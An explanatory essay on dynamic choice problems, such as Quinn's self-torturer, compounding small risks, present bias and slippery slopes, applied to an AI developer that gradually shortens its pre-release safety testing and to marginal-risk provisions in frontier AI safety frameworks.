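# When each safety compromise looks acceptable but the sequence of them is catastrophic

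## The problem and its terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves someone's concerns badly, although each choice seems to serve them well. It applies the definition to saving for retirement, addiction and damage to the environment. An organisation can face the same problem when it approves a long run of small reductions in safety, each better than the alternative at the time, and ends in a state it would have refused at the start. Decision theorists, who study the reasoning behind choices, have analysed such series mostly through imaginary cases about one person. Sociologists and engineers know them from the histories of real accidents.

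Suppose a company that develops AI models tests each new model for 60 days before release. Before the next release, a manager proposes 59 days, so that the model reaches customers a day sooner and the testers can start on its successor. The testers check their records and find no fault that a 59-day test would have missed, so the company sees no loss and approves the cut. One release later, the manager proposes 58 days on the same grounds and with the same kind of evidence, and the company approves that too. Restoring a day is hard once contracts and launch dates have adjusted to the shorter schedule, and this example assumes for simplicity that it is impossible. After fifty such cuts, the test lasts ten days. If the manager had proposed going from 60 days to ten at the outset, in return for all fifty gains together, the company would have quickly refused.

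The company uses stepwise acceptance, which means it approves each change by comparing it only with the state just before it. Each cut reduces the safety margin, which is how much more can fail or be removed before harm occurs. Drift is the gradual loss of that margin through many individually approved changes. Drift can remove much of the margin before anyone is harmed, and the company may have released all fifty models without an accident.

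### Quinn's self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn gave the problem its best-known form in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). He imagined a person, the self-torturer, who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the steps are so small that he cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings. At the start of each week he may try out and compare any settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays at that setting or advances by one. He receives $10,000 for each advance and can never reverse it.

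Settings that are far apart do feel different, and the high ones hurt a great deal. In the words of the essay's reprint, *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the self-torturer would in the end "gladly relinquish his fortune and return to 0". Reaching the top setting takes him a little over nineteen years and brings his fortune to $10 million. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, makes the case less fantastic by noting that constant, lifelong pain need not be very intense at any one moment to ruin the years that remain.

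Paying more for each step does not resolve the puzzle. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman offer the wearer $100,000 a step and stipulate that, from some setting upwards, no sum of money would make the wearer prefer that setting to 0.

Two features of the set-up account for much of the difficulty. First, the self-torturer is never offered the choice that matters most to him. At setting 500, he can spend his trial period comparing 500 with 0, and he may wish he were back at 0, but he can only choose between 500 and 501. Second, he has no clear line to stop at. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* quotes Quinn as saying that no empirical test could pick out the first setting that the self-torturer likes less than 0. Nor could a test find the first setting at which his preference becomes unclear. Telling him to stop just before things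 get bad therefore doesn't tell him which setting to stop at.

### Why no ranking fits these preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more worthy of choice. Here, x ≻ y means "the chooser prefers x to y". Preferences are transitive if, for all options x, y and z, x ≻ z whenever x ≻ y and y ≻ z. For example, if someone with transitive preferences prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, they also prefer tea to water.

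Now let each number stand for stopping for good at that setting, with the money earned by then. The self-torturer's preferences are:

1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2, … , 1000 ≻ 999, and 0 ≻ 1000.

These preferences are cyclic, because he prefers each option to the one before it, yet prefers the first to the last. Cyclic preferences cannot be transitive. Suppose they were. Then 2 ≻ 1 and 1 ≻ 0 would imply 2 ≻ 0, and adding 3 ≻ 2 would imply 3 ≻ 0. Applying the rule 999 times would give 1000 ≻ 0. But he prefers 0 to 1000, and nobody can prefer each of two options to the other, so the supposition is false.

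No score for the settings can match his preferences, because it would have to rise at every step from 0 to 1,000 and yet be higher at 0 than at 1,000. Any theory on which people should choose the option with the highest score therefore cannot be applied to his case.

The cycle arises because each setting feels the same as the next, but settings far enough apart feel different. Three options are enough to produce such a cycle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example with three cups of coffee, containing one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when he tastes no difference, he prefers less sugar. So he prefers one lump to two and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and because he has a sweet tooth, he prefers three to one.

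In the test-period example, the company prefers 59 days to 60, 58 to 59, and so on down to ten over eleven, yet it prefers 60 days to ten. A weakness for money or comfort can produce this pattern, but so can concern for the public good. In Portmore's example, an authority is deciding how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. It would always rather order one citizen fewer, since one person's emissions hardly count, yet it would rather order everyone than no one. Such preferences are irrational under standard decision theory, though many philosophers dispute this, and Portmore observes that they are quite common.

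### Three ways of choosing in a series

How a person acts in a series of choices depends on his preferences and on whether he looks ahead to later choices or back to earlier plans. Decision theorists distinguish three types of chooser.

- A myopic chooser takes the better option at each step without predicting later steps. In the example, a myopic company cuts a day at every release and ends at ten days.
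- A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best option given that prediction. A sophisticated company that foresees fifty cuts in a row compares 60 days with ten and refuses the first cut.
- A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it even when a departure looks better at the time. A resolute company decides at the start to stop at, say, 45 days, and stops there although 44 looks better once it arrives.

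Gustafsson describes myopia as treating each choice "as if it were the only choice you would ever make". He distinguishes it from naive choice. Like a resolute company, a naive one surveys all the possible plans and settles on 45 days, but it never asks whether it will keep to the plan. At 45 days it reviews the remaining options and finds a better plan. An outsider could not tell the two companies apart until the test period had shrunk to 45 days.

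Portmore gives the simple argument that if the self-torturer would go on to 1,000 once he had advanced to 1, then his first choice is really between 0 and 1,000, and he should stay at 0. This leaves open whether he would go on, which a sophisticated chooser has to forecast. The usual method is backward induction, which starts from the last choice and works towards the first.

Suppose that the company would give up fewer than 25 days of testing for the resulting gains, but never 25 or more. (A real company would have no such sharp line.) Suppose also that a refusal is final. If testing lasted from 11 to 34 days, the company would go down to ten. At 35 days it would stop, because further cuts would lead to ten, a loss of 25 days. From 36 to 59 days it would go down to 35. At 60 days it would refuse the first cut, because that cut would lead to 35, again a loss of 25 days.

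The sophisticated company therefore stays at 60 days and avoids the slide. But it would prefer 45 days, with fifteen gains, to 60 with none, and it cannot have 45 because it cannot count on itself to stop there. The resolute company goes to 45 days and stops. Quinn favoured keeping to a plan in this way, though critics object that by stopping at 45 days such a company acts against its own preference.

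### Neither recklessness nor ignorance

A careful person could accept any one step in these series if it were offered alone, with nothing to follow. A reckless manager, by contrast, takes a step whose danger is plain and too great to accept. White, borrowing the point from Tenenbaum and Raffman, requires any solution to the puzzle to allow that each offer is acceptable on its own. In White's view, to fault the single offer is to deny that there is a puzzle. A solution has to explain why it matters that the offers come in a series and that the chooser knows where repeated acceptance leads.

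Ignorance does not explain the outcome either. The self-torturer can feel setting 1,000 during a trial period before he earns his first $10,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman's wearer knows that each advance will bring another offer just like it, and Portmore assumes a self-torturer who is, and will remain, fully informed and rational. Similarly, the company's managers could all agree at every meeting that ten days of testing is too short and still not see that as an objection to going from 34 days to 33.

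Many familiar failures over time involve a change of mind. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to stay on their island. Someone who means to save for old age prefers the larger, later reward until the smaller one comes close. The self-torturer, by contrast, wants more money and less pain in the last week, just as he did in the first. Quinn also rules out weakness of will, saying that the self-torturer has the willpower to stop.

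This matters for institutions because the usual defences work by catching individual bad decisions. Openness, better information and more conscientious staff all help against recklessness and ignorance, but an auditor who read the company's fifty approvals one at a time, each with its evidence attached, might still pass every one.

White separates the practical question of how the self-torturer can avoid a terrible setting from the theoretical question of what mistake he makes if he continues to the highest one. A rule such as "stop at 45 days" could settle the practical question for the company even if philosophers still disagreed about the theoretical one. It is harder to say whether that is the right kind of rule, because the remedy depends on why the steps together lead to catastrophe.

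The analogy between current and test days weakens here. If all that matters to the self-torturer is how he feels, a step he cannot feel arguably does him no harm, but a fault that the testers miss is there whether or not anyone notices it. Perhaps each lost day lets a few more faults through, too few to show in the company's records. Every cut would then have done some harm, and finer measurement would reveal it to the manager who approves the cut. Alternatively, each release after a shortened test may carry its own small chance of disaster, which the managers knew from the start. They would then learn nothing new from finer measurement and would need a limit on how often they take the chance. Or the lost days may do no harm until the test falls below some critical length, which nobody knows. In that case the managers could do little except keep the test well above the length they think is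 critical.

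## How small steps add up to a disaster

Suppose the company in the test-period example releases its fiftieth model after ten days of testing, and the model causes a disaster. An investigator who reads the fifty approvals could explain in several ways how they led to it. The company may have taken a small risk too many times, or crossed a threshold that nobody could see. It may have kept making exceptions it had planned not to make. Its cuts may have done little harm on their own but more when competitors made the same cuts. Or each cut may have made the next one easier to approve. These explanations can overlap, but they differ in what the managers could have known beforehand.

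### Independent risks

Let p be the chance that one step causes a disaster, and suppose that the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. One step passes safely with probability 1 − p, two steps with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster in n steps is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A rule that accepts any step with at most 0.1% added risk would approve every step in a long series at that limit, even as the total risk grew. Fifty such steps give a 4.9% chance of disaster. The chance passes one half at step 693 and reaches 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, after 1,000 steps.

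Parfit (1984) makes the same point in *Reasons and Persons* about nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each of the many components in their reactors has a one-in-a-million chance a day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With a hundred reactors and a thousand such components in each, the engineers would run that risk a million times in ten days. The chance of a catastrophe in that time would again be about 63%, because running a one-in-N risk N times gives roughly that figure whenever N is large.

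The calculation above assumes that each step adds a 0.1% risk only once, but a cut in testing normally stays in force. If each of the fifty cuts adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of every release from then on, the tenth release carries a 1% risk and the fiftieth carries 5%. The chance of at least one disaster in the fifty releases is then about 73%, compared with 4.9% if each cut affects only one release. A manager who approves "0.1% added risk" should know whether it applies to one release or to every release from then on.

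Older industries avoid some of this problem by setting risk limits per unit of exposure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. The British nuclear industry considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. Multiplying such a limit by the hours flown or years of operation gives a total risk. Ten million flight-hours at the aviation limit, for example, carry about a 1% chance of such a failure. With a limit per change, the total can't be calculated unless the number of changes is also set.

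A long series of small risks can still be worth taking. Suppose each step brings a company a gain b and has a probability p of causing a disaster that costs L. If the company goes by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, it accepts a step when b is greater than pL. Repeating the step n times multiplies both sides by n, so the whole series is worth taking if a single step is. For example, if each step brings $1 million and carries a 0.1% chance of losing $600 million, the expected loss per step is $600,000 and the step is worth taking. A thousand such steps are also worth taking, although a disaster is then more likely than not. Even if the first disaster ends the series, the company can expect to take about 632 steps and come out about $253 million ahead on average.

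If the managers look at those figures and still call the series a bad one, their method of judging each step was flawed. They may have underestimated the loss, since even the first step was not worth taking if L is above $1 billion. Or they may care about the overall chance of disaster, in which case they used a limit on each step when they needed a limit on the total.

The argument assumes that L stays the same. But a disaster that bankrupts the company would also wipe out its earlier gains, so the company has more to lose after every success. With the same figures, it would have $1 billion at stake after 400 gains. The expected loss from another step would then equal the gain, so the company should stop.

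Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that expected value settles such cases. They describe a smoker for whom each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of a mutation that leads to cancer. Since the trade-off never changes, under standard theory the only rational policies are always smoking and never smoking. Similarly, a parent could rationally leave a child out of the car seat on one short trip only if willing to do it on every such trip. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to believe, because a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to avoid endangering her life unduly seems perfectly rational. She seems to have a limit on her total risk, and no fixed weight on each cigarette's risk can express that limit.

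### A hidden threshold

Some series of compromises do no harm until they reach a critical step. Suppose exactly one of 100 steps causes the disaster, and it is equally likely to be any of them. The first step carries a risk of 1%. After k safe steps, the disastrous one must be among the remaining 100 − k, so the next step carries a risk of 1/(100 − k). That is 2% after 50 safe steps and 10% after 90.

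A manager who has approved ninety safe steps may well grow more confident that the next one will be safe. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a way to quantify this confidence. It assumes that every step has the same unknown chance of disaster and that, before any evidence, all values of this chance are equally likely. After k safe steps, the chance that the next one ends in disaster is 1/(k + 2), which is about 1% at k = 90.

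| Safe steps so far | Risk of the next step, if there is a cliff | Risk of the next step, by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 49 | 2% | 2% |
| 90 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 99 | 100% | 1% |

Neither column contains a mistake. Laplace's rule suits repeated trials of the same thing, such as fifty releases after an unchanged 60-day test. But the company shortened the test each time, and a safe release after an eleven-day test is only indirect evidence about whether a ten-day test is enough. Sudden jumps in risk are also common in engineered systems, where each step may remove one backup and nothing fails as long as at least one backup remains.

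The 10% figure depends heavily on the assumption that a cliff exists. If there is an even chance that there is no cliff, the risk of the next step rises only from 0.5% at the start to 0.9% after ninety safe steps, because a long safe record is also evidence that there is no cliff. If the chance of no cliff is one in ten, the risk after ninety safe steps is 4.7%. The risk rises as the safe record grows in all these cases, but a manager who wants to stop the series on this basis needs some reason to believe that a cliff exists.

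In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling suggests that the Soviet Union met such a threshold in Cuba. He writes that the Soviets had long tested American tolerance there, apparently unaware that it had a limit, or perhaps hoping that it would grow as the Americans got used to being tested.

### Present bias

Unlike the self-torturer, many people who drift change their minds along the way, because they give extra weight to rewards that are close in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with discount curves, which plot how much a person values a future reward as its date approaches. The curve for a small, early reward can cross the curve for a larger, later one. Experiments suggest that this often happens in people and other animals.

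Suppose a manager can skip a final safety check and release a model on Friday, which is worth 6 to her, or run the check and release a sounder model on Monday, which is worth 10. She discounts each reward by dividing its value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Ten days before that Friday, the early release is worth 6/11, or 0.55, and the later one 10/14, or 0.71, so she plans to run the check. On the Friday itself, the early release is worth 6 and the later one 10/4, or 2.5, so she skips the check. Her preference reverses three and a half days before the Friday, even though nothing she knows about the check or the model has changed.

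When she turns to the next release, also ten days away, she again plans to run the check. Like the person who means to save for old age, she may keep planning to do it and never do it.

Impatience alone does not have this effect. If the manager discounted both rewards by the same percentage for each day of waiting, their value to her would grow in the same proportion as the Friday approached, and on the day she would still prefer the one she had preferred ten days earlier.

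Present bias is hard for a manager to notice in herself because she is sincere each time she says that skipping a safety check is a one-off. She judges the risk correctly and still intends to follow the rule in future. A company could show the same pattern if its managers are responsible for this quarter's launch date but someone else will be responsible for next year's faults.

### Many hands

Many people may also take one small step each. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times a day. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but together they inflict severe pain. The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

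Parfit holds that these Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they did under the old method, and he offers two explanations. One is that each torturer does a tiny harm to each of a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal of harm. The other is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. The first explanation requires that pain can get worse without anyone being able to notice. Parfit thinks it can, but Shrader-Frechette (1987) objects that his arguments treat pain as the model for all harm and assume that "at least as bad as" is transitive when applied to pains.

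To compare the two, Parfit supposes that one morning only one torturer turns up, and that the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer presses his button once. Parfit is inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to base his argument on what the group does. If those people are right, an inspector could not tell whether a press was wrong without knowing what the other torturers were doing.

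Small harms can add up even when each one is perceptible. In an example of Parfit's, each car on the road might delay a thousand other people by two seconds. Suppose there are 1,001 commuters and each saves ten minutes by driving instead of taking the bus. If they all drive, each gains ten minutes but loses 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, even though no single car delays anyone by more than two seconds.

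Competing AI developers can be in this position when they judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the difference between its risk and some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that thirteen organisations had frontier safety frameworks, or published rules for handling models with dangerous capabilities, in October 2025. At least six of these frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Such a provision lets a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic reasoned in its framework that the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would then be small. OpenAI allowed the change only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

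Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge this well, since they know little about each other's safeguards. They also point out that harm to users, such as bad health advice, grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the risk. They argue that even if companies assessed risks perfectly, many small increases could accumulate unnoticed across the industry.

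How much risk accumulates depends on the baseline. Suppose that regulators allow any new model that is at most 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After fifty releases that each add the full 5%, the riskiest model is more than eleven times as risky as the one they started from. If they had kept comparing new models with that original one, they would have stopped the second release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the alternative in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as a static historical standard, which is a threshold set at a specific point in time.

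The moving baseline matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and developers cannot take them back. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge each open-weight release against the one before, and rejects the practice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparison with existing models, arguing that a model adds little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But it acknowledges that a comparison at the time of release cannot establish how much harm may follow.

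A developer can often say correctly that its own compromise adds little risk, even when the combined risk is large. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagined three developers who each have an 80% chance of building a powerful AI. If any of them succeeds, there is only a 10% chance that the result does what its makers intend. The risk of a bad outcome is then 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two. Each developer could correctly say that withdrawing alone would lower the risk by less than three percentage points, but if all three withdrew, the risk would be zero.

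Some courts reject the defence that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his disease. No mine could have prevented the disease through its own precautions alone, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

### Steps that change the next decision

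Schelling says a child must have invented salami tactics. Told to stay out of the water, the child sits on the bank with his bare feet in it, arguably not yet "in" the water. Then he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He starts to wade, and goes a little deeper while his parents think it over. Soon they are telling him not to swim out of sight. Each time they allow a step, they change what they can reasonably object to next.

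In international politics the term has a narrower sense. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines it as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. Its examples include the American annexation of Florida in the 1810s and Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine two centuries later. In this sense of the term, someone intends the end state from the start. In the test-period example, that could be a manager who always wanted a ten-day test but knew that asking for it outright would fail.

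A slippery slope can happen without anyone planning it. Legal scholar Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* defines it as any situation in which a decision A, which you may find appealing, materially increases the probability that others will bring about B, which you oppose. Volokh describes several ways this can happen. A may lower the cost of B. For example, gun registration makes confiscation much cheaper because the government then knows who owns guns. A may also change people's attitudes or shift political power towards those who want B.

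Another of Volokh's mechanisms is closer to drift. People have little time, so they let small changes through without much thought, and anyone who objects to one risks looking petty or extreme. This may lead judges to move a legal rule from A to B to C to D, even though they would never have gone directly from A to D.

The company could slide in much the same way. When the test takes 60 days, halving it would mean dismissing half the testers, and the managers would vote against it. But if the company leaves a few posts empty after each small cut to the test, it will eventually have only enough testers for a 30-day test. The managers could then halve the original test without dismissing anyone, but restoring it would require a round of hiring.

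According to Volokh, whether to accept A depends on how much you like A, how much you dislike B, and how likely A is to lead to B. Suppose A would bring you a benefit of 10 and B a harm of 100. If A raises the chance of B from 2% to 5%, it adds 3 to the expected harm, which is less than the benefit, so you should accept A. If it raises the chance to 15%, it adds 13, so you should refuse.

Critics reply that most feared slippery slopes never occur, and that a society that heeded every such warning could do nothing. Volokh grants much of this. Creating a police department is a first step towards a police state, and some places have become police states, but we accept police departments anyway. A first step can even make a later one less likely, for instance when gun registration prompts gun owners to organise against further controls. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* likewise claims only that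 one step makes the next more likely, though the next may still be unlikely.

Nobody seems to have counted how often the slippery slopes people warn about actually occur, and a count would be hard to interpret. Some may not have occurred because people heeded the warning. Where the feared step did follow the earlier one, it might have happened anyway. Volokh cites two newspaper reports about Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993, an official of the town's health commission denied that its rules to keep minors from using cigarette machines were a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000, the commission banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. But American attitudes to smoking were changing throughout those years, and the ban might well have come without the earlier rules.

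The objection is a good one against anyone who predicts that a slippery slope will occur. It has less force when B is a catastrophe, because even a small increase in the chance of B can outweigh all of A's benefits. Still, anyone who warns of a slope should be able to name the mechanism by which A would lead to B.

Schelling adds that "salami tactics do not always work". If a defender sometimes reacts to trespasses too small to warrant a response, the other side can no longer tell how much is safe and is less tempted to trespass again.

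An investigator who suspected one of these structures would have to look beyond the approvals themselves.

| Structure | What the approval of one step shows | Information that would reveal the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | The risk is within the limit per step | The number of steps to come, and whether each added risk ends with its step or stays in force |
| Hidden threshold | No harm so far | Evidence that a threshold exists, and trials beyond the current step in a setting where failure is harmless |
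| Present bias | A reasonable one-off exception | What the same people planned some weeks earlier, and how many exceptions they have already made |
| Many hands | A negligible contribution | What everyone else is doing, and the total risk measured against a fixed baseline |
| Changed conditions for the next decision | A minor change to current practice | How earlier steps altered costs, staffing, attitudes or precedents, and whether the managers once rejected the same proposal |

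## Whether any single step is a mistake

An investigator who knew how the fifty cuts led to the disaster might still want to know which approval was wrong. Philosophers disagree about the same question in the case of the self-torturer. Some think at least one advance adds pain that outweighs the money he gets for it, so he should refuse it even if no other advance followed. Others think he could defend each advance on its own and still be irrational to make them all. The dispute matters to anyone halfway through such a series, who needs to know where to stop but may learn from a theory only that a stopping point must exist.

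### A step that costs more than it pays

Standard decision theory offers an argument that at least one step is bad. At setting 1,000 the self-torturer would gladly give back his $10 million to be free of the pain, so the pain does him more than $10 million worth of harm. If that harm is the sum of the harms from the thousand advances, the average advance does more than $10,000 worth of harm, so at least one advance does more harm than the $10,000 he gets for it can offset. The first such advance is his tipping point.

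The wearer can't feel any single advance of the dial, but a thousand advances that each added no pain would not add up to agony. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, deny that every advance is harmless. In their version of the case, as Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it, the wearer tries the settings in different orders and calls each one "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. She then receives a record of how often she used each description at each setting. Since the lowest and highest settings clearly feel different, the frequencies must change somewhere between neighbouring settings. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine that she calls one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that she should treat such a difference as evidence of more pain at the higher setting. Her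 expected pain therefore rises as the dial advances, and at some point the increase outweighs the money.

Quinn wanted a case in which no single step could be detected, even by comparing the two neighbouring settings with a third. Tenenbaum and Raffman reject the tipping point, but they show that no such case is possible. If neighbours couldn't be told apart even this way, whatever felt the same as one setting would also feel the same as the next. Setting 0 feels the same as setting 1, so it would also feel the same as 2, then 3, and so on up to 1,000. But setting 1,000 hurts a great deal and setting 0 doesn't hurt at all.

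An increase in expected pain does not by itself justify refusing a step. Suppose the wearer treats the difference between 3.7% and 4% as an extra 0.3% chance of spending her life in moderate rather than slight pain. She should then turn down $10,000 only if she would pay more than about $3.3 million to avoid that worse life. She would also need about 65,000 trials of each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, so a tipping point could exist and be of no use to her.

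Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) suggest that people overlook the tipping point because of similarity-based choice, in which someone who finds two options nearly alike in one respect ignores it and decides by another. Neighbouring settings are nearly alike in pain, so the wearer decides by the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this explanation implausible, because people usually correct such errors once they see that their preferences are circular, whereas people who understand the self-torturer's circle don't know which preference to give up. But we would also expect this if the bad step were real and very hard to locate. Tenenbaum and Raffman's stronger reply is that a mental shortcut is mistaken only if it misses some independent truth, and the wearer's own preferences are supposed to settle how much pain is worth how much money.

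Tenenbaum and Raffman also object that the wearer may care only about how she feels now, and that the words she would use at other times don't create a difference she feels today. They also describe Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as some middle setting of the device. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection, with none to follow, that will worsen the pain by less than he can notice. If his pain happens to be at the tipping point, standard theory requires him to refuse, yet it seems obvious that he should accept.

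Arntzenius and McCarthy could reply that money matters less to the wearer as she grows richer, so that eventually even a slight pain outweighs another payment. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she might want to return all the money and go back to 0 before she reaches that point. This answer fails if a single scale measures how well off she is, because she can't fall below where she started on that scale unless some earlier step lowered her position. So it can persuade only someone who already doubts that one scale could fit her preferences.

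Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoker is a better counterexample, because every cigarette carries the same small risk. If smoke instead damaged her lungs bit by bit, she might in principle find the cigarette at which further damage outweighs the pleasure. With a constant risk, there is no such cigarette to find. Tenenbaum and Raffman also point to airport body scanners, where experts have suggested that frequent flyers might prefer a pat-down, although each scan carries the same tiny risk.

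Someone could accept a tipping point for gradual damage and look for another answer where the risk is constant. On this view, the investigator in the test-period example can look for a first bad approval only if the harm from losing a day grew as the test got shorter. Even then, the argument establishes only that such an approval exists.

### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why it should matter to the wearer that the offers come in a series. They imagine a wearer who forgets every earlier advance and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems to act reasonably each time, even if he ends up in agony. The ordinary self-torturer makes the same choices but seems irrational. A theory based only on the two settings on offer can't explain the difference.

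Their explanation relies on what they call a vague project, such as writing a book. The project takes many small acts, none of which is necessary, and nobody can say exactly what would count as success. A writer who puts down the newspaper and goes back to work could have read one more article and still finished the book, but if she keeps reading whenever one more article would make no difference, she never finishes.

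A commuter who needs milk and passes seven grocery shops on the way home can skip any six of them, but if he has skipped the first six, he has to stop at the seventh. The writer's case is different because no opportunity is the last one.

On this account, the self-torturer has two vague projects, which are to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. To be rational, he must succeed acceptably in both. He is also permitted to refuse an advance that he would prefer to accept, since he could not otherwise keep the pain within bounds. He does not have to use this permission at any particular setting, but if he never uses it, his conduct as a whole is irrational even though no single choice was. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality". Barry has no such permission, because his one injection is not part of a series that threatens his comfort, so he should take the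 money.

An auditor who accepted this could find that the company had failed to keep its testing adequate, and rightly decline to name the approval at which it failed. But the auditor could give the managers little help beforehand. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that there is no best setting to find, because the two projects can't be measured on a common scale. They don't find it mysterious that people can stop without a rule. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web will often stop in time, though no particular second of browsing was one too many. That is true of many memos, but the stakes are much lower than in safety testing, because failing to stop in time only makes the memo late.

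*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a philosophy blog post, rejects the starting point. It treats the interest in avoiding pain as a matter of degree, and finds it strange that a writer would aim for a vague standard of "good enough". If less pain is always better, each advance sets the self-torturer back a little, and he can ask each time whether the money makes up for it. There is then a tipping point again, a step at which the money no longer does. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the self-torturer's preferences seem reasonable only because most people are committed to a fairly painless life and would not sell it for any sum. They challenge critics to describe a self-torturer who has no such commitment and still seems rational.

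White thinks that the permission is too loose. He imagines someone whose office is near a nuclear plant leaking radiation. Staying to work on an article would probably shorten her life considerably, and leaving would not delay the article at all. Working at her desk serves a vague project, but it would be absurd to say that this permits her to stay. A natural repair is to require her to choose an option that greatly helps one project when giving up the alternative would make no noticeable difference to any other. But under that rule the self-torturer would have to go to setting 1,000, because $10,000 is a great help to him and one more advance makes no noticeable difference to his comfort. White concludes that Tenenbaum and Raffman need to explain when the permission applies.

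### A tipping point with no exact place

The problem resembles a long-standing philosophical puzzle, the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap. But anyone who starts with 10,000 grains and applies that principle often enough will end up calling five grains a heap. Most theorists conclude that the principle fails at some point, and that this point is either unknowable or indeterminate.

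Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), argues that the self-torturer's reasoning fails in the same way. Tenenbaum and Raffman had already replied that the self-torturer is asking whether a little more pain is worth the money, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson agrees, but points out that the answer can be vague too. The early advances are clearly worth it, the late ones clearly aren't, and for those in between it is vague.

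Elson first gives a precise version, in which each setting adds 5 units of value in money and the cost of the pain grows by about a third from each setting to the next. His formulas give these values:

| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
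| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

This self-torturer should stop at 10. Advancing to 11 leaves him only 0.8 units worse off, which may be why a single step too far doesn't look like a mistake. If he checked only whether he was still better off than at 0, he would get no warning until he had lost nearly all his gains, because he is still slightly ahead at 15 before falling far behind at 16.

Real preferences are less exact, so there is a zone of candidates for the best setting rather than a single point. Elson says that no setting in the zone is clearly better than another, and that any setting outside it is clearly not the best. The self-torturer should pick any setting inside the zone. This narrows the search more than Tenenbaum and Raffman do, although the zone may be wide and its edges are vague.

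Elson gets this result by assuming that each advance hurts slightly more than the last. He admits that if the difference is truly imperceptible, it is hard to justify refusing $10,000, and he says that nobody has yet fully explained the puzzle. The company's managers can't take much comfort from that admission, since some of their cuts may have done harm that nobody noticed.

### Unacceptable outcomes

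The self-torturer's preferences between pairs of settings can't alone determine where he should stop. Whatever setting he stops at, he prefers another one, either the next setting up or, if he has reached 1,000, setting 0. Portmore, following the philosopher Erik Carlson, notes that a theory that forbids an option whenever a preferred one is available would forbid all 1,001 settings.

Chrisoula Andreou, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on dynamic choice, holds that rational choice depends on how people rank options against each other and also on how they sort them into categories such as good, acceptable and terrible. The self-torturer finds setting 1,000 terrible, and he could have stopped at many settings that he finds acceptable. On Andreou's view, he is therefore irrational to end up at 1,000, even though he preferred each setting to the one before it.

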